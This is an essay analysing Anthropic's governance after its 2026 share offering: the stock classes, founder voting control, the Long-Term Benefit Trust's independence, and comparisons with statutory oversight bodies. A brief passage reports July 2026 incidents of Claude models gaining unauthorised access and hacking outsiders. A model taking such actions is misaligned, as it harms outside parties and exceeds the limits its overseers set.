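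The clause could still do harm, because some of the trustees' duties are broad. A judge could easily identify the breach if they appointed a colleague without consulting the chief executive. But the trustees must also use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission, and another commenter asked whether this gave them a duty to see that the company made money. If they elected directors who had promised to stop all new releases for two years, long-term stockholders could argue in court that the trustees had abandoned the pursuit of profit. The stockholders would probably lose, because judges usually leave such decisions to trustees unless the trustees have abused their discretion, but the trustees might spend months defending themselves.

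The minimum holding period makes lawsuits by short-term investors less likely. Without it, an investor who thought safety was holding back profits could buy a large stake, sue the trustees to pressure them, and sell once the share price rose. If the required stake were 1%, many institutions could threaten a suit on their own, but at 20% they would have to organise a group.

Anthropic has its own right to enforce the Trust, but its board would normally have the final say over an important lawsuit in the company's name. Until April 2026, directors whom the trustees hadn't chosen could have authorised one. A united majority of Trust-elected directors could refuse to sue the people who elected them. That would make the trustees safer from management, but it would leave large stockholders as the only enforcers likely to act if the trustees had broken the rules.

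## What the 2026 share-offering terms do to the Trust

The terms Anthropic proposed in October 2026 are now in force. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. Zinner found that the final prospectus kept the two main terms: 50.1% of the general stockholder vote for the founders and four of the seven board seats for the Trust.

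The old stockholder override, which Fortune (2026) called a kill switch in June, could hardly have stayed the same after the offering, because it depended partly on the votes of preferred stockholders. Preferred stock normally converts to common stock when a company lists, and all five classes of stock described in Anthropic's S-1 are common stock.

According to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve the founders' special share. The share now exists, so they evidently approved it. It is less clear whether the trustees agreed to the new rules for changing the Trust. If the trust agreement was changed without their consent, a supermajority of stockholders must have changed it, and that would have been the first time stockholders overrode the trustees. The agreement's amendment history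 should show whether the trustees consented.

### The five classes of stock

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other ordinary stockholders | General matters, including the election of three directors, at one vote per share; together these shares have 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
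| F | The co-founders' company, which holds the only share | The same general matters as Class A, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | The election and removal of four directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |

Class N lets large companies own part of Anthropic without voting on how it is run. Zinner reports that Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%. Amazon's figure is above the 12% cap in its agreement, so the cap probably applies to a different measure of its holding. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the offering.

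The Public Benefit Fund also holds Class N stock. Lichtenberg puts its holding at 846.8 million shares, a figure that Anthropic's first announcement of the fund did not give. Whoever runs the fund can give away a great deal of money but gains no general vote. Class N shares become voting Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so such sales by the fund would give the buyers votes.

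### How one share keeps 50.1% of the vote

Class F stock belongs to a limited liability company that Anthropic calls the Founder LLC. Popular AI lists its first members as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The founders decide together how to vote the share.

The Class F share's votes adjust so that they always equal 50.1% of the total, whereas most shares carry a fixed number of votes. If there are 10 billion Class A votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then sells another billion Class A shares, the Class F share's votes rise to about 11.04 billion, so the sale dilutes only the existing Class A holders. If the Class F share's votes had stayed at 10.04 billion, the founders would have had 47.7% of the vote and lost their majority.

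Popular AI reports that a majority of the continuing founders, currently four of seven, decides how the Class F share votes. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A votes, so Class A holders in effect decide. Public investors' votes therefore count mainly when the founders deadlock.

The share lapses once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three founders remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote, and those two could be Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are brother and sister. Readers can check the founder agreement, Exhibit 99.2 to the S-1, for what counts as leaving and whether a founder can quit a job at Anthropic and stay in the Founder LLC.

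Founders don't need to keep much stock to keep their voting power. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. If all seven did that, they would together own about 34 million shares, roughly 0.2% of the company, and still have a majority of the general vote.

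### Why the founders can't elect the Trust's directors

Anthropic holds two separate elections for its board. In the general election, Class F and Class A holders choose three directors. In the other, the Trust chooses four using the Class T share, the only share that votes. The founders' 50.1% of the vote applies only to the general election, and Popular AI warns against adding it to the Trust's voting power.

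The founders have still gained power on the board. Before the offering, preferred stockholders elected one of the three directors whom the Trust did not choose. The general vote now fills that seat, so the founders can choose all three. This matters most when one of the Trust's four seats is empty, because the founders' three directors can then tie any vote.

Since February 2026 the Trust has had the right to elect four directors, but Zinner reports that one of those seats carries an "additional approval requirement". Zinner's chart doesn't show who has to approve. If the founders or their directors do, they could refuse candidates for the fourth seat and hold the Trust to three directors, one short of a majority. If the approval is a formality, the requirement changes little. The certificate of incorporation should identify the approver, and it may also explain why Anthropic wrote in the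 S-1 that the Trust "generally" has authority over these directors.

The final prospectus also clarifies that trustees choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee, and that they can renew each other's terms without limit. Notice is a lighter duty than consultation, but the duty to consult may still apply. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, sits on that committee, so she learns of a new trustee before the appointment.

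### One vote worked through

Suppose a stockholder proposes that Anthropic publish the trustees' pay, and the founders oppose it. Assume for simplicity that there are 10 billion Class A shares and that everybody votes.

Dario Amodei would also vote the shares of the two charities whose irrevocable proxies Rijo found. An irrevocable proxy lets someone else vote an owner's shares, and the owner can't withdraw it at will. In the example, the charities hold a total of 200 million Class A shares, which is an invented figure.

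| Voter | Votes |
|---|---|
| Class F share | 10.04 billion |
| Founders' own Class A shares (seven holdings of 240 million) | 1.68 billion |
| Charities' shares that Dario Amodei votes | 0.20 billion |
| Everyone else's Class A shares | 8.12 billion |
| Total | 20.04 billion |

If everyone else supports the proposal, it gets 8.12 billion votes, or 40.5%, and loses. Even if the charities and the founders' own Class A shares also supported it, the Class F share would defeat it by itself. Anthropic wrote in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

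The charities' shares can matter when the founders disagree. Suppose three founders support the proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, so no majority directs the Class F share. Each side has 720 million of the founders' Class A shares. Other stockholders cast 4.10 billion votes for the proposal and 4.02 billion against. Dario Amodei, one of the opponents, votes the charities' 200 million shares against it.

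That makes 4.82 billion Class A votes for the proposal and 4.94 billion against. The Class F votes divide in the same proportions, so the proposal fails with 49.4% support. It would have passed without the charities' shares. This assumes that the deadlock rule counts every Class A share. Lichtenberg, however, describes the share as following the public's Class A votes. If the rule leaves out shares that founders own or control, the proxies would make no difference here either.

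The proxies also show how the founders could donate shares and keep the votes. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, which is about 1.34 billion of their Class A shares. If every charity that received shares signed a similar proxy, the founders would still control the votes on the donated shares, which make up more than 13% of the Class A stock in this example. Nothing in the accounts of the filing suggests that they plan to do this, and Rijo lists only two such proxies.

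### Whether founders and employees can overrule the Trust

A resolution about trustees' pay would not change the Trust's powers. Changing those powers takes a different procedure, which, in Mowshowitz's summary, lets the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The summary is part of a list of takeaways and gives no percentages. The exact thresholds still need to be checked in the certificate of incorporation and the trust agreement, which contain the binding procedure.

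Other descriptions of Class E stock are consistent with this reading. Anthropic wrote in the S-1 that the stock carries votes only on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. A tie-breaking vote is useful only when two sides can block each other, and the founders and the Trust are the obvious pair.

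If this is right, the founders would probably first vote the Class F share for a change to the Trust. The employees would then vote their Class E stock, and their approval would replace the trustees' consent. The founders couldn't make the change alone, or there would be no reason to involve the employees. This is a reconstruction from short descriptions, and the filed text may add conditions such as a board vote or a waiting period.

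A real tie-breaker might also let the trustees and employees together overrule the founders, perhaps by ending the Class F share early. The Trust would then be much stronger than Mowshowitz's summary suggests. None of the descriptions mentions such a power, so there is little basis for assuming it exists, but the certificate should show whether it does.

Public stockholders probably could not veto a change that takes power away from the Trust. Class A holders vote separately on charter amendments that harm their own rights, but reducing the Trust's power would not harm those rights and might even give them a larger say. They could block the change only if the documents gave them a separate vote on it, in which case founders and employees could not overrule the Trust without them.

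Trustees have a stronger legal claim to a veto, because an amendment that removed Class T's right to elect directors would plainly harm Class T. One way to avoid the veto is to change the trust agreement first, as may have been possible before the offering. Another is for the certificate itself to provide that Class T's rights end after a specified vote. Delaware law lets a company make the rights of its stock depend on later events, so the vote would end those rights without an amendment. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic must have used one of these methods or something similar.

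The threshold is harder to interpret than it was before the offering because the founders start with so many votes. Using the 10 billion Class A shares from the example, the table shows what would happen if the override depended on all general votes. These thresholds are illustrative, not the filed terms.

| Share of general votes required | Votes required | Votes the founders need beyond their own and the charities' | As a share of everyone else's votes |
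|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | Just over 10.02 billion | None | None |
| Two-thirds | 13.36 billion | 1.44 billion | 18% |
| 75% | 15.03 billion | 3.11 billion | 38% |
| 85% | 17.03 billion | 5.11 billion | 63% |

The founders could meet a two-thirds requirement with fewer than one in five of the remaining votes. With an 85% requirement, they could still win even if holders of more than a third of the other shares objected. A supermajority of general votes would therefore protect the trustees poorly, making the separate employee vote the more important safeguard.

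How well the employee vote protects the Trust depends on details of Class E stock that the short descriptions omit. Giving each employee one vote would spread power widely, while allocating stock by pay or seniority would favour managers. If employees lose their stock when they leave, the executives who hire and dismiss staff have some control over who can vote. Anthropic planned to create the class only when the offering closed and issue it to employees afterward, so any assessment of the Trust today also depends on whether they have received it.

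OpenAI's crisis in 2023 shows how an employee vote might go. More than 700 of about 770 employees, or about 90%, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Sam Altman returned. That would be enough to meet almost any voting threshold. A public letter puts more pressure on people than a secret ballot would, and Anthropic's staff may be more worried about safety than OpenAI's were. But like OpenAI's employees, many of them probably own shares that would lose value in a long dispute.

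### After most founders have left

The Trust gains no formal powers when the Class F share lapses, and it still elects four of the seven directors. But no single holder will have a majority in the general election any more, so the other three directors will answer to a scattered group of investors. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. That fairly describes who would have the most influence, though the trustees would still have to act through directors.

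The charities' shares would also count for more once the Class F share is gone. In the example, they rise from 1% of the general vote to 2%. Even a block that small can decide a close election when nobody has a majority. The proxies' terms should show whether the proxies would still be in force then.

At that point the board will also split into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, KSL reported. With seven directors, the groups would probably have three, two and two members, and stockholders would elect one group each year. Companies adopt this system to slow hostile takeovers. It adds little protection while the Trust holds four seats, because a buyer who won the other three would still be in the minority.

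Staggered terms would matter much more if the Class T stock disappeared, because someone who bought most of Anthropic's voting shares could then compete for all seven seats. If all seven came up for election every year, the buyer could take over the board at one meeting. With staggered terms, a takeover would require at least two annual elections, which would give the existing directors, employees and governments time to respond.

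KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for the loss of the Class T stock, with the stated aim of preserving "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, Anthropic's directors would have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. This is a weak substitute for the Trust, because directors have wide discretion in weighing that purpose. Delaware law lets stockholders sue over how directors weigh it, and in a listed company they need only $2 million of stock to do so, about 24,000 shares at the offering price. People outside the company who might be harmed by its models can't bring such a suit.

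The order in which the two special shares disappear may be the most important part of the succession plan. If the Class F share goes first, the Trust's powers outlast the founders'. If the Class T share goes first, Delaware's ordinary rule would have the remaining voting stockholders elect the four directors the Trust used to choose. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, the founders would then elect the whole board with their 50.1%. Ending the Trust's powers also requires the founders' votes, so they would be voting on whether to take over those powers themselves.

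If changing the Trust requires the founders' votes, nobody may be able to override the trustees after the Class F share lapses. The trustees would then be more independent than at any time since 2023, and less answerable to anyone. Given its reasons for wanting a failsafe, Anthropic has probably named a successor to the founders' role, and who that is will matter a great deal.

### Insiders as protectors or as the people to be checked

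The argument for the new terms is that Anthropic can no longer choose its investors. Before the offering, it knew the main ones and could decide whom to admit. Now anyone can buy Class A shares, including funds that want higher profits this year. If public stockholders could overrule the Trust, its survival might depend on people who had owned the stock for a week. On this view, the new terms move the override from outside investors to insiders who share the mission. KSL quotes Anthropic's description of the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

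Another reason to change the old rule was that many small investors in listed companies never vote, so a threshold of 85% of all shares might have been impossible to reach even if the trustees had plainly abused their position. Founder control is also common in this industry. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The founders of such companies can often choose the entire board, while Anthropic's can choose only three of its seven directors.

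The Associated Press story *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) includes an example that supports this side, from Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis. He said Elon Musk offered so much more for Twitter than it was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors can weigh other interests against the price. At Anthropic, stockholders who resented a refusal couldn't easily vote the directors out, because the Trust and the founders elect all of them.

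The case against the new terms is that the Trust is meant to restrain Anthropic's own leaders as well as its investors, and two of the seven founders are the chief executive and the president. If Mowshowitz is right, the people the Trust should check now hold half of the power to remove it, and people who work for them hold the other half.

The founders also have a large financial interest in the company. At the offering price, 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion, so each founder would still have about $4 billion after giving away 80%. If delaying a new model cut the share price by 5%, a founder would lose about $1 billion on paper today, or $200 million after the donations. Anthropic excludes anyone with such a stake from serving as a trustee, but the founders, who can help overrule the trustees, have some of the largest stakes in the company.

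A shared mission does little to answer this objection, because people with the same beliefs tend to make the same mistakes. In the Associated Press story, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, described Silicon Valley as an echo chamber in which people really believe that their work is good for humanity. Founders who removed the Trust would probably sincerely believe that the mission required it. It would also be hard to prove them wrong, because there is no agreed figure for public benefit to compare with the share price, and experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

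The new terms protect the Trust better than the old ones did when investors want faster growth and the founders side with the trustees, because investors can't do anything without the founders. The new terms probably protect it less when the founders oppose the trustees, because the founders used to need the votes of outside investors and now appear to need only those of their own employees. The second kind of dispute matters more for judging the trustees' independence, since in the first kind the founders would defend the Trust anyway.

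Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School what would make a commitment to safety last even when it conflicts sharply with profit. Tallarita studies unequal voting rights and companies that promise to serve more than their stockholders. He and Lucian Bebchuk had earlier argued that such promises achieve little when they rely on the discretion of leaders whose incentives still favour stockholders.

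That argument applies to the public benefit form, which relies on discretion. The Trust is a partial answer, because its trustees hold no stock and so have less reason to favour stockholders. Letting founders and employees override the Trust weakens that answer, because both groups usually gain when the share price rises. Their power poses the greatest risk to the Trust when safety conflicts with profit, which is when the Trust is most needed.

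Anthropic could make the commitment more durable without giving up its failsafe. It could require approval for any override from someone who neither owns its stock nor works for it, such as a court or a retired judge. It could also delay the effect of an override vote by six months, so that founders couldn't remove the trustees during an argument about a particular model. The trust agreement may already include either condition, which would be a good reason to think better of the new terms.

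Listing has made it harder to override the Trust secretly. A US public company generally has to report a charter amendment or a change of control within four business days. Anthropic counts as a controlled company because of the Trust's power over the board, so ending that power would be difficult to keep out of its filings. A smaller change to the trust agreement, such as a new rule for removing trustees, might not trigger the same report, and outsiders would have to compare successive filed versions of the agreement to notice it.

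## Looking for evidence of independence in what the trustees have done

The filed terms set out what the trustees can do, but not whether they would use those powers against the people who run Anthropic. Evidence of that has to come from the trustees' conduct, and most of their work happens in private. Anyone reading the public record should decide beforehand what would count as evidence. Otherwise, depending on their opinion of Anthropic, they could take a year without visible conflict as a sign either that the trustees and management agree or that the trustees have lost their independence.

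### Conduct that would count as evidence

The most useful evidence is conduct that deferential trustees would rarely produce.

| Conduct | Why it would count | In Anthropic's announcements and the press coverage discussed here |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a candidate whom management wanted on the board or the Trust | Deferential trustees would accept the suggestion | No case, though a refusal would normally stay private |
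| Removing a Trust-elected director | It costs the trustees goodwill and, for a time, a vote on the board | No case; Jay Kreps resigned |
| Disagreeing with management in public | It puts a trustee's seat and working relationships at risk | No case |
| Getting management to change a decision | It demonstrates influence, if the trustees caused the change | Anthropic changed course at least once in 2026, but nobody has credited the trustees |
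| Endorsing a contested decision and giving reasons | Outsiders can check the reasons against the facts | General praise of the company's leaders |

The last row is included because an independent trustee could study a contested decision and side with management. If the trustee then published the reasons, named the risk the company was accepting and described what would change their mind, outsiders could judge the reasoning. They couldn't do that if the trustee only praised the leaders' seriousness.

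Choosing directors is the trustees' most important act, but it is weak evidence of their independence because management might have chosen the same people. A company that sells to governments and lobbies over AI law would value a director like Chris Liddell, who knows Washington, though the trustees may have elected him for quite different reasons. Electing someone management clearly wouldn't have picked, such as a safety researcher who had criticised Anthropic's releases, would give outsiders much stronger evidence.

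### Why silence fits both agreement and weakness

Trustees may stay quiet because they agree with a decision, because they objected to it and won the argument in private, or because they fear management or the override that could strip them of their powers.

Silence from the trustees is only weak evidence that they are deferential, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the trustees seem equally likely to be independent or deferential. Faced with a contested decision, independent trustees would object publicly 20% of the time, deferential trustees would do so 5% of the time, and both would otherwise stay silent. Silence would then raise the probability that the trustees are deferential from 50% to just 54%, while a public objection would raise the probability that they are independent from 50% to 80%.

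If each silence were separate evidence, three in a row would bring the chance of deference to 63%. But they probably aren't separate, because trustees who had decided to keep all their advice private would be silent every time. The second and third silences therefore add little evidence.

The trustees may also be silent because nobody has told them about a problem. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes three channels through which staff can raise safety concerns: an emergency alert system, a forum for general concerns and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its safety policy. The description promises confidentiality and protection from retaliation, but doesn't mention the Trust. If the reports go only to management, the trustees hear about a breach when management decides to tell them.

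### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and matching safeguards to the results. Under earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. But the 2023 version allowed looser limits in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor, and under the 2024 version Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted the third version, which dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

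Under the 2023 and 2024 versions of the policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who runs the policy, proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the Trust. The trustees could give their views but had no vote. If Anthropic followed the same procedure in February, it consulted Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had joined only a month earlier. That wouldn't show what they said, however.

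Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises a public exchange in October between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin included the abandoned commitments in a list of nine complaints about the company. Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. In that summary, neither man mentions the trustees. It is not established whether the trustees approved of the change, objected to it or took no position.

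The directors elected by the Trust had limited means of stopping the policy. Liddell joined the board in the same month, so Trust-elected directors held either two of five seats or three of six when the board considered it. They would have been outnumbered with two seats and could have tied the vote with three, but the chief executive may already have had the power to break ties.

Trust-elected directors held a majority for 38 days that spring, but Calvin's list indicates that the commitment was still gone in October. This is slightly better evidence than silence, because those directors could have restored the commitment by voting together.

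There are ordinary explanations. Vas Narasimhan had only just joined, and few new directors would begin by reopening a major policy that the board had settled two months earlier. The four directors also owed the company their own judgement, whatever the trustees thought. The episode suggests that restoring the promise was not an urgent priority for all four of them, but it doesn't show whether the trustees ever asked for it.

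Calvin also objected to the separate "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic has created alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy, saying it was weaker and put no binding limits on how the company uses models internally. The trustees' right to be consulted about the policy doesn't automatically extend to the framework. If Anthropic moved important rules there, the trustees could lose their say over them without anyone amending the trust agreement.

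### The incidents of July 2026

The four trustees then in office had an obvious occasion to act after the three incidents of unauthorised access by Claude models. Anthropic later announced changes to its alignment and security work.

Calvin also criticised a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed misconfiguration for incidents of Claude hacking outsiders and denied that the incidents were evidence of "misaligned goals". The company later retreated from that letter. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Amodei told Calvin that the matter "could have been handled better".

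This change of course, listed in the table above, would be good evidence of independence if the trustees had read the letter, thought it misleading and pressed for a correction. But members of Congress, outside researchers and Anthropic's own staff also had reasons to press for one. A dated note from the trustees, sent before the public criticism began, would distinguish their influence from everyone else's.

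Cuéllar's move to an executive post in August makes the public record harder to interpret. Anything he has said about the incidents since then comes from a company officer. His statements as a trustee in July would be more useful, particularly if he was already discussing the job.

### What trustees have said in public

The trustees' statements in Anthropic's notices are prepared and general, as such statements normally are. When Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson left in January 2026, Bahl said she had been impressed by how seriously Anthropic's leaders approached safety. Robinson praised the leaders' and trustees' commitment to safety and public benefit, and how well that commitment had "endured" as the company grew.

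About a month later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Robinson's praise was so broad that it would have fitted a decision to keep the promise or to drop it, so it can't be evidence of what he thought about dropping it. The change doesn't make him insincere or wrong, since he may not have known it was coming, and someone can care about safety and think a unilateral pause useless.

Later statements are no more specific about oversight. Christopher Stubbs told Kahn's magazine in a statement that he used AI tools in his research every day and, as a grandfather, wanted the technology to benefit humanity in the long term. These are reasons for joining, and it would be unreasonable to expect criticisms from a new trustee. Interviewing a trustee after a year in office about a particular disagreement would be a much better test of independence.

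Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives the trustees a more suitable place to comment, in the "closing commentary" from the Trust at its end. The commentary fills at most two pages, since it begins on page 17 and the appendix begins on page 19. In the twelve pages before it, the company assesses its own progress.

Anthropic controlled the publication. It released the *Public Benefit Report* on its own site, with a foreword by Daniela Amodei and the assessment under the heading "Our assessment". On the page introducing the report, the company describes the exercise as taking stock of what it is doing for the public and of the work ahead. None of this shows that anyone edited the trustees' words. Their independence here depends on whether they could insist on including a criticism that management disliked.

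The commentary's value as evidence therefore depends on how specific it is. Praise for the company's mission would add little to the appointment notices. If the trustees disputed one of Anthropic's conclusions, that would be the clearest public sign of independence so far. A reasoned defence of the February change would also be valuable. It is worth comparing the two pages with the company's first goal, that developers can build and release powerful AI "without severe, irreversible harms". The July incidents are directly relevant to that goal.

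Daniela Amodei's foreword shows why an outside voice would help. She wrote that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith and that the company owed the public an honest accounting. But her opening examples are all benefits, such as Claude helping the World Health Organization's Africa office produce an Ebola report in under an hour and helping security workers find more than 33,000 serious software flaws. A company can be trusted to find its own successes, so the trustees would add most by examining the failures.

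Anthropic plans to publish the report every year, so the commentaries will become easier to judge. Trustees who asked for something in 2026 could say in 2027 whether the company had done it. If they never mention an earlier request, outsiders will have some reason to think they aren't keeping track.

### The critics' case and the replies to it

Critics have different complaints about the Trust, and appointing a former Federal Reserve chair did not end their doubts. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) calls Bernanke a heavyweight but says critics still question the governance structure.

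Mowshowitz's distinction between a good-governance body and an AI safety body also implies a prediction about the trustees' conduct. After the February change, a good-governance body would ask whether management had consulted the right people and given the board an accurate account, while a safety body would ask whether dropping the promise made a catastrophe more likely. Trustees could check the process conscientiously and still let a dangerous decision through. The public record fits a Trust that acts as a good-governance body, but it would also fit one that asks hard technical questions in private.

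*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of a harsher essay, which calls the Trust and the board weak, opaque and influenced by investors. According to the essay, Anthropic had committed itself to raising the alarm, or pushing for pauses, if the evidence on AI risk turned out badly, but had never made clear how it would decide to stop. The essay also argues that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than formal safety rules do.

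The charge about investors is the weakest, because Amazon and Google have no general votes and the co-founders now have a majority. The published trust agreement partly answers the complaint about opacity, since it shows the rules but not how the trustees use them. The complaint about stopping is the strongest, because the February change gave Anthropic more discretion over when to pause, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the trustees should have intervened.

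The charge about competition has some support in Anthropic's S-1. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in the filing is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. This is the commercial plan that trustees would be most likely to examine closely. A reasoned answer from them would carry more weight than one from managers whose shares depend on the plan.

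Amodei defended the company's strategy in the exchange with Calvin. He argued that Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that a company can act responsibly, and that this works far better when the company is a leader in the field. He also listed decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill, including its support for California's AI safety law, strict filters against biological weapons, the delay of its Mythos model and its clash with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz agreed about the losses, but thought that other considerations had forced several of the decisions.

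Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up profit for safety, but they don't show that the trustees made it do so. Amodei offered them in defence of the company's record, not the Trust's. If management is responsible, the trustees' independence is harder to observe, because good trustees would have less to oppose. If the trustees had argued for the Mythos delay while executives wanted an earlier release, Anthropic could publish that fact to its own advantage.

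Given the Trust's original purpose, years without a public quarrel may also mean that nothing has yet called for one. Anthropic said in 2023 that it wanted the trustees to deal with extreme events and leave daily business alone. In January 2026 it described their work as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership on increasing AI's benefits and reducing its risks.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects trustees to comment on prices, products or ordinary hiring. It doesn't cover the February change, because a promise to pause is a rule for extreme events and should be debated before one happens. It also doesn't fully cover the July incidents, which were small compared with the catastrophes the Trust exists to prevent but involved models acting outside the limits their developer had set. The trustees didn't have to speak publicly about either, but a body with this purpose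 should at least have formed a view on both and be able to tell the public that it did.

### What the record permits, and what would permit more

The Trust has not visibly changed or opposed a major decision about safety, which supports a modest judgement against it as a public check. The record doesn't show that the trustees are captured, since that would require knowing what they wanted and whether they gave it up under pressure. Anthropic's description of them as an independent check may be accurate, but the record doesn't support it either, because the company has published the trustees' credentials and very little about their work.

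A few disclosures would change this, and most need not reveal a trade secret.

| Disclosure | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The date and substance of the trustees' advice on the February 2026 policy, with the company's response | Whether Anthropic consulted them in time, and whether they approved or objected |
| How each Trust-elected director voted on that policy | Whether those directors ever act differently from management |
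| The number of information requests the trustees make each year, and the number Anthropic refuses | Whether the trustees investigate, and whether the company cooperates |
| Whether anonymous safety reports reach the trustees directly | Whether silence could mean that they didn't know |
| The rules for editing their annual commentary | Whether they can publish a criticism without permission |
| The reason each trustee leaves, including any refusal to renew a term | Whether dissenters lose their seats |

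Both numbers in the third row are necessary. If Anthropic refused no requests last year, it may have cooperated fully, or the trustees may not have asked for anything. Two refusals out of forty requests would suggest an active Trust and a mostly cooperative company, while thirty would suggest a serious conflict that nobody outside could see.

Anthropic could reasonably object that publishing advice makes people less candid. A trustee might soften a warning if investors would read it the next day, and early disclosure could help an attacker exploit a weakness in a model. Waiting a year to publish would address much of these concerns, and the company could remove technical details. Neither concern justifies withholding the number of requests or the rules for editing the commentary.

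The trustees could provide some of this themselves. As loops noted, the Trust has no duty to make public filings, but that doesn't prevent the trustees from publishing. Their confidentiality terms may limit what they can reveal about models and customers, but they could still use next year's commentary to say whether they supported the February change and whether anyone at Anthropic had asked them to alter the text.

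## What changes when independence is set by law

Anthropic and its trustees can decide how much to publish about their dealings, beyond what securities law requires of any listed company. At some other organisations, a legislature has defined what makes an overseer independent, or a public official can take the organisation to court. Comparing the Trust with these arrangements helps show which of its weaknesses come from being private and which any small group of part-time overseers would have.

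Four arrangements are useful comparisons for the Trust. US-listed companies must have an audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the accounts. Danish law regulates foundations that own businesses. OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to the largest AI developers.

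| Arrangement | Who defines independence | Who appoints the overseers | Who can change the rules | Who can enforce them | What must be disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Trust | Anthropic, in the trust agreement | Serving trustees | Apparently the founders and employees together, without the trustees' consent | Anthropic and large, long-term stockholders | Only what securities law requires of Anthropic |
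| US audit committees | Congress and the SEC | The company's board | Congress, and the SEC within limits | The SEC and the stock exchange | The members' names and any exemption the company uses |
| Danish business-owning foundations | Parliament | Whoever the foundation's statutes name | Parliament; for a foundation's own statutes, its board with official consent | The Danish Business Authority | Annual accounts |
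| OpenAI's 2025 commitments | The for-profit company's board, within agreed limits | The nonprofit's board appoints the for-profit's directors | OpenAI and California's attorney general together | California's attorney general, in a San Francisco court | A yearly public report, and advance notice to officials of some changes |
| State AI laws | No definition for overseers inside the company | The company | The state legislature | State officials | Safety frameworks and serious incidents |

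### A fee ban that the company's own board applies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 301 places two restrictions on audit committee members. According to Mondaq's *SEC Issues Final Rules on Audit Committee Standards*, a member may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company, directly or indirectly, apart from pay for serving on the board or its committees. A member also may not be an "affiliated person" of the company, which roughly means someone who controls it or works for it as an executive.

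The rules for audit committees are much looser about share ownership than Anthropic's rule. An audit committee member can own $10 million of the company's stock and receive more as board pay, while a trustee with a single share would break Anthropic's rule. Section 301 is stricter about side payments. Nothing suggests that Anthropic pays Ben Bernanke separately for contributing to its economic research, but if it did, the payment might still fit the company's phrase "time and service". An audit committee member who took any such fee would no longer count as independent.

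The fee ban also has a gap that matters for trustees who run charities. A US Senate subcommittee that investigated Enron reported in 2002 that the company had paid one member of its audit committee a consulting retainer, and that another member ran a cancer centre to which Enron and its chairman had donated. Section 301, which Congress wrote after Enron, would bar the retainer but would probably allow the donations, because a gift to a charity is not a fee for anyone's services. Anthropic's July 2026 wording has much the same gap.

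Independence from the company is also limited, because its own directors decide who passes the test. Mondaq's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Listing Standards for Audit Committees* describes a test in which the board must determine that a member takes no such fees and is not an affiliate. The directors can get this wrong or judge a colleague too generously, but they must apply a definition they didn't write and can't amend.

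The penalty for breaking the rule is severe. On 9 April 2003 the SEC told the exchanges not to list any company that didn't comply, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence*. Delisting hurts the stockholders the rule is meant to protect, so exchanges have good reason to let companies fix a breach first. The threat probably works because complying costs a company less than being delisted.

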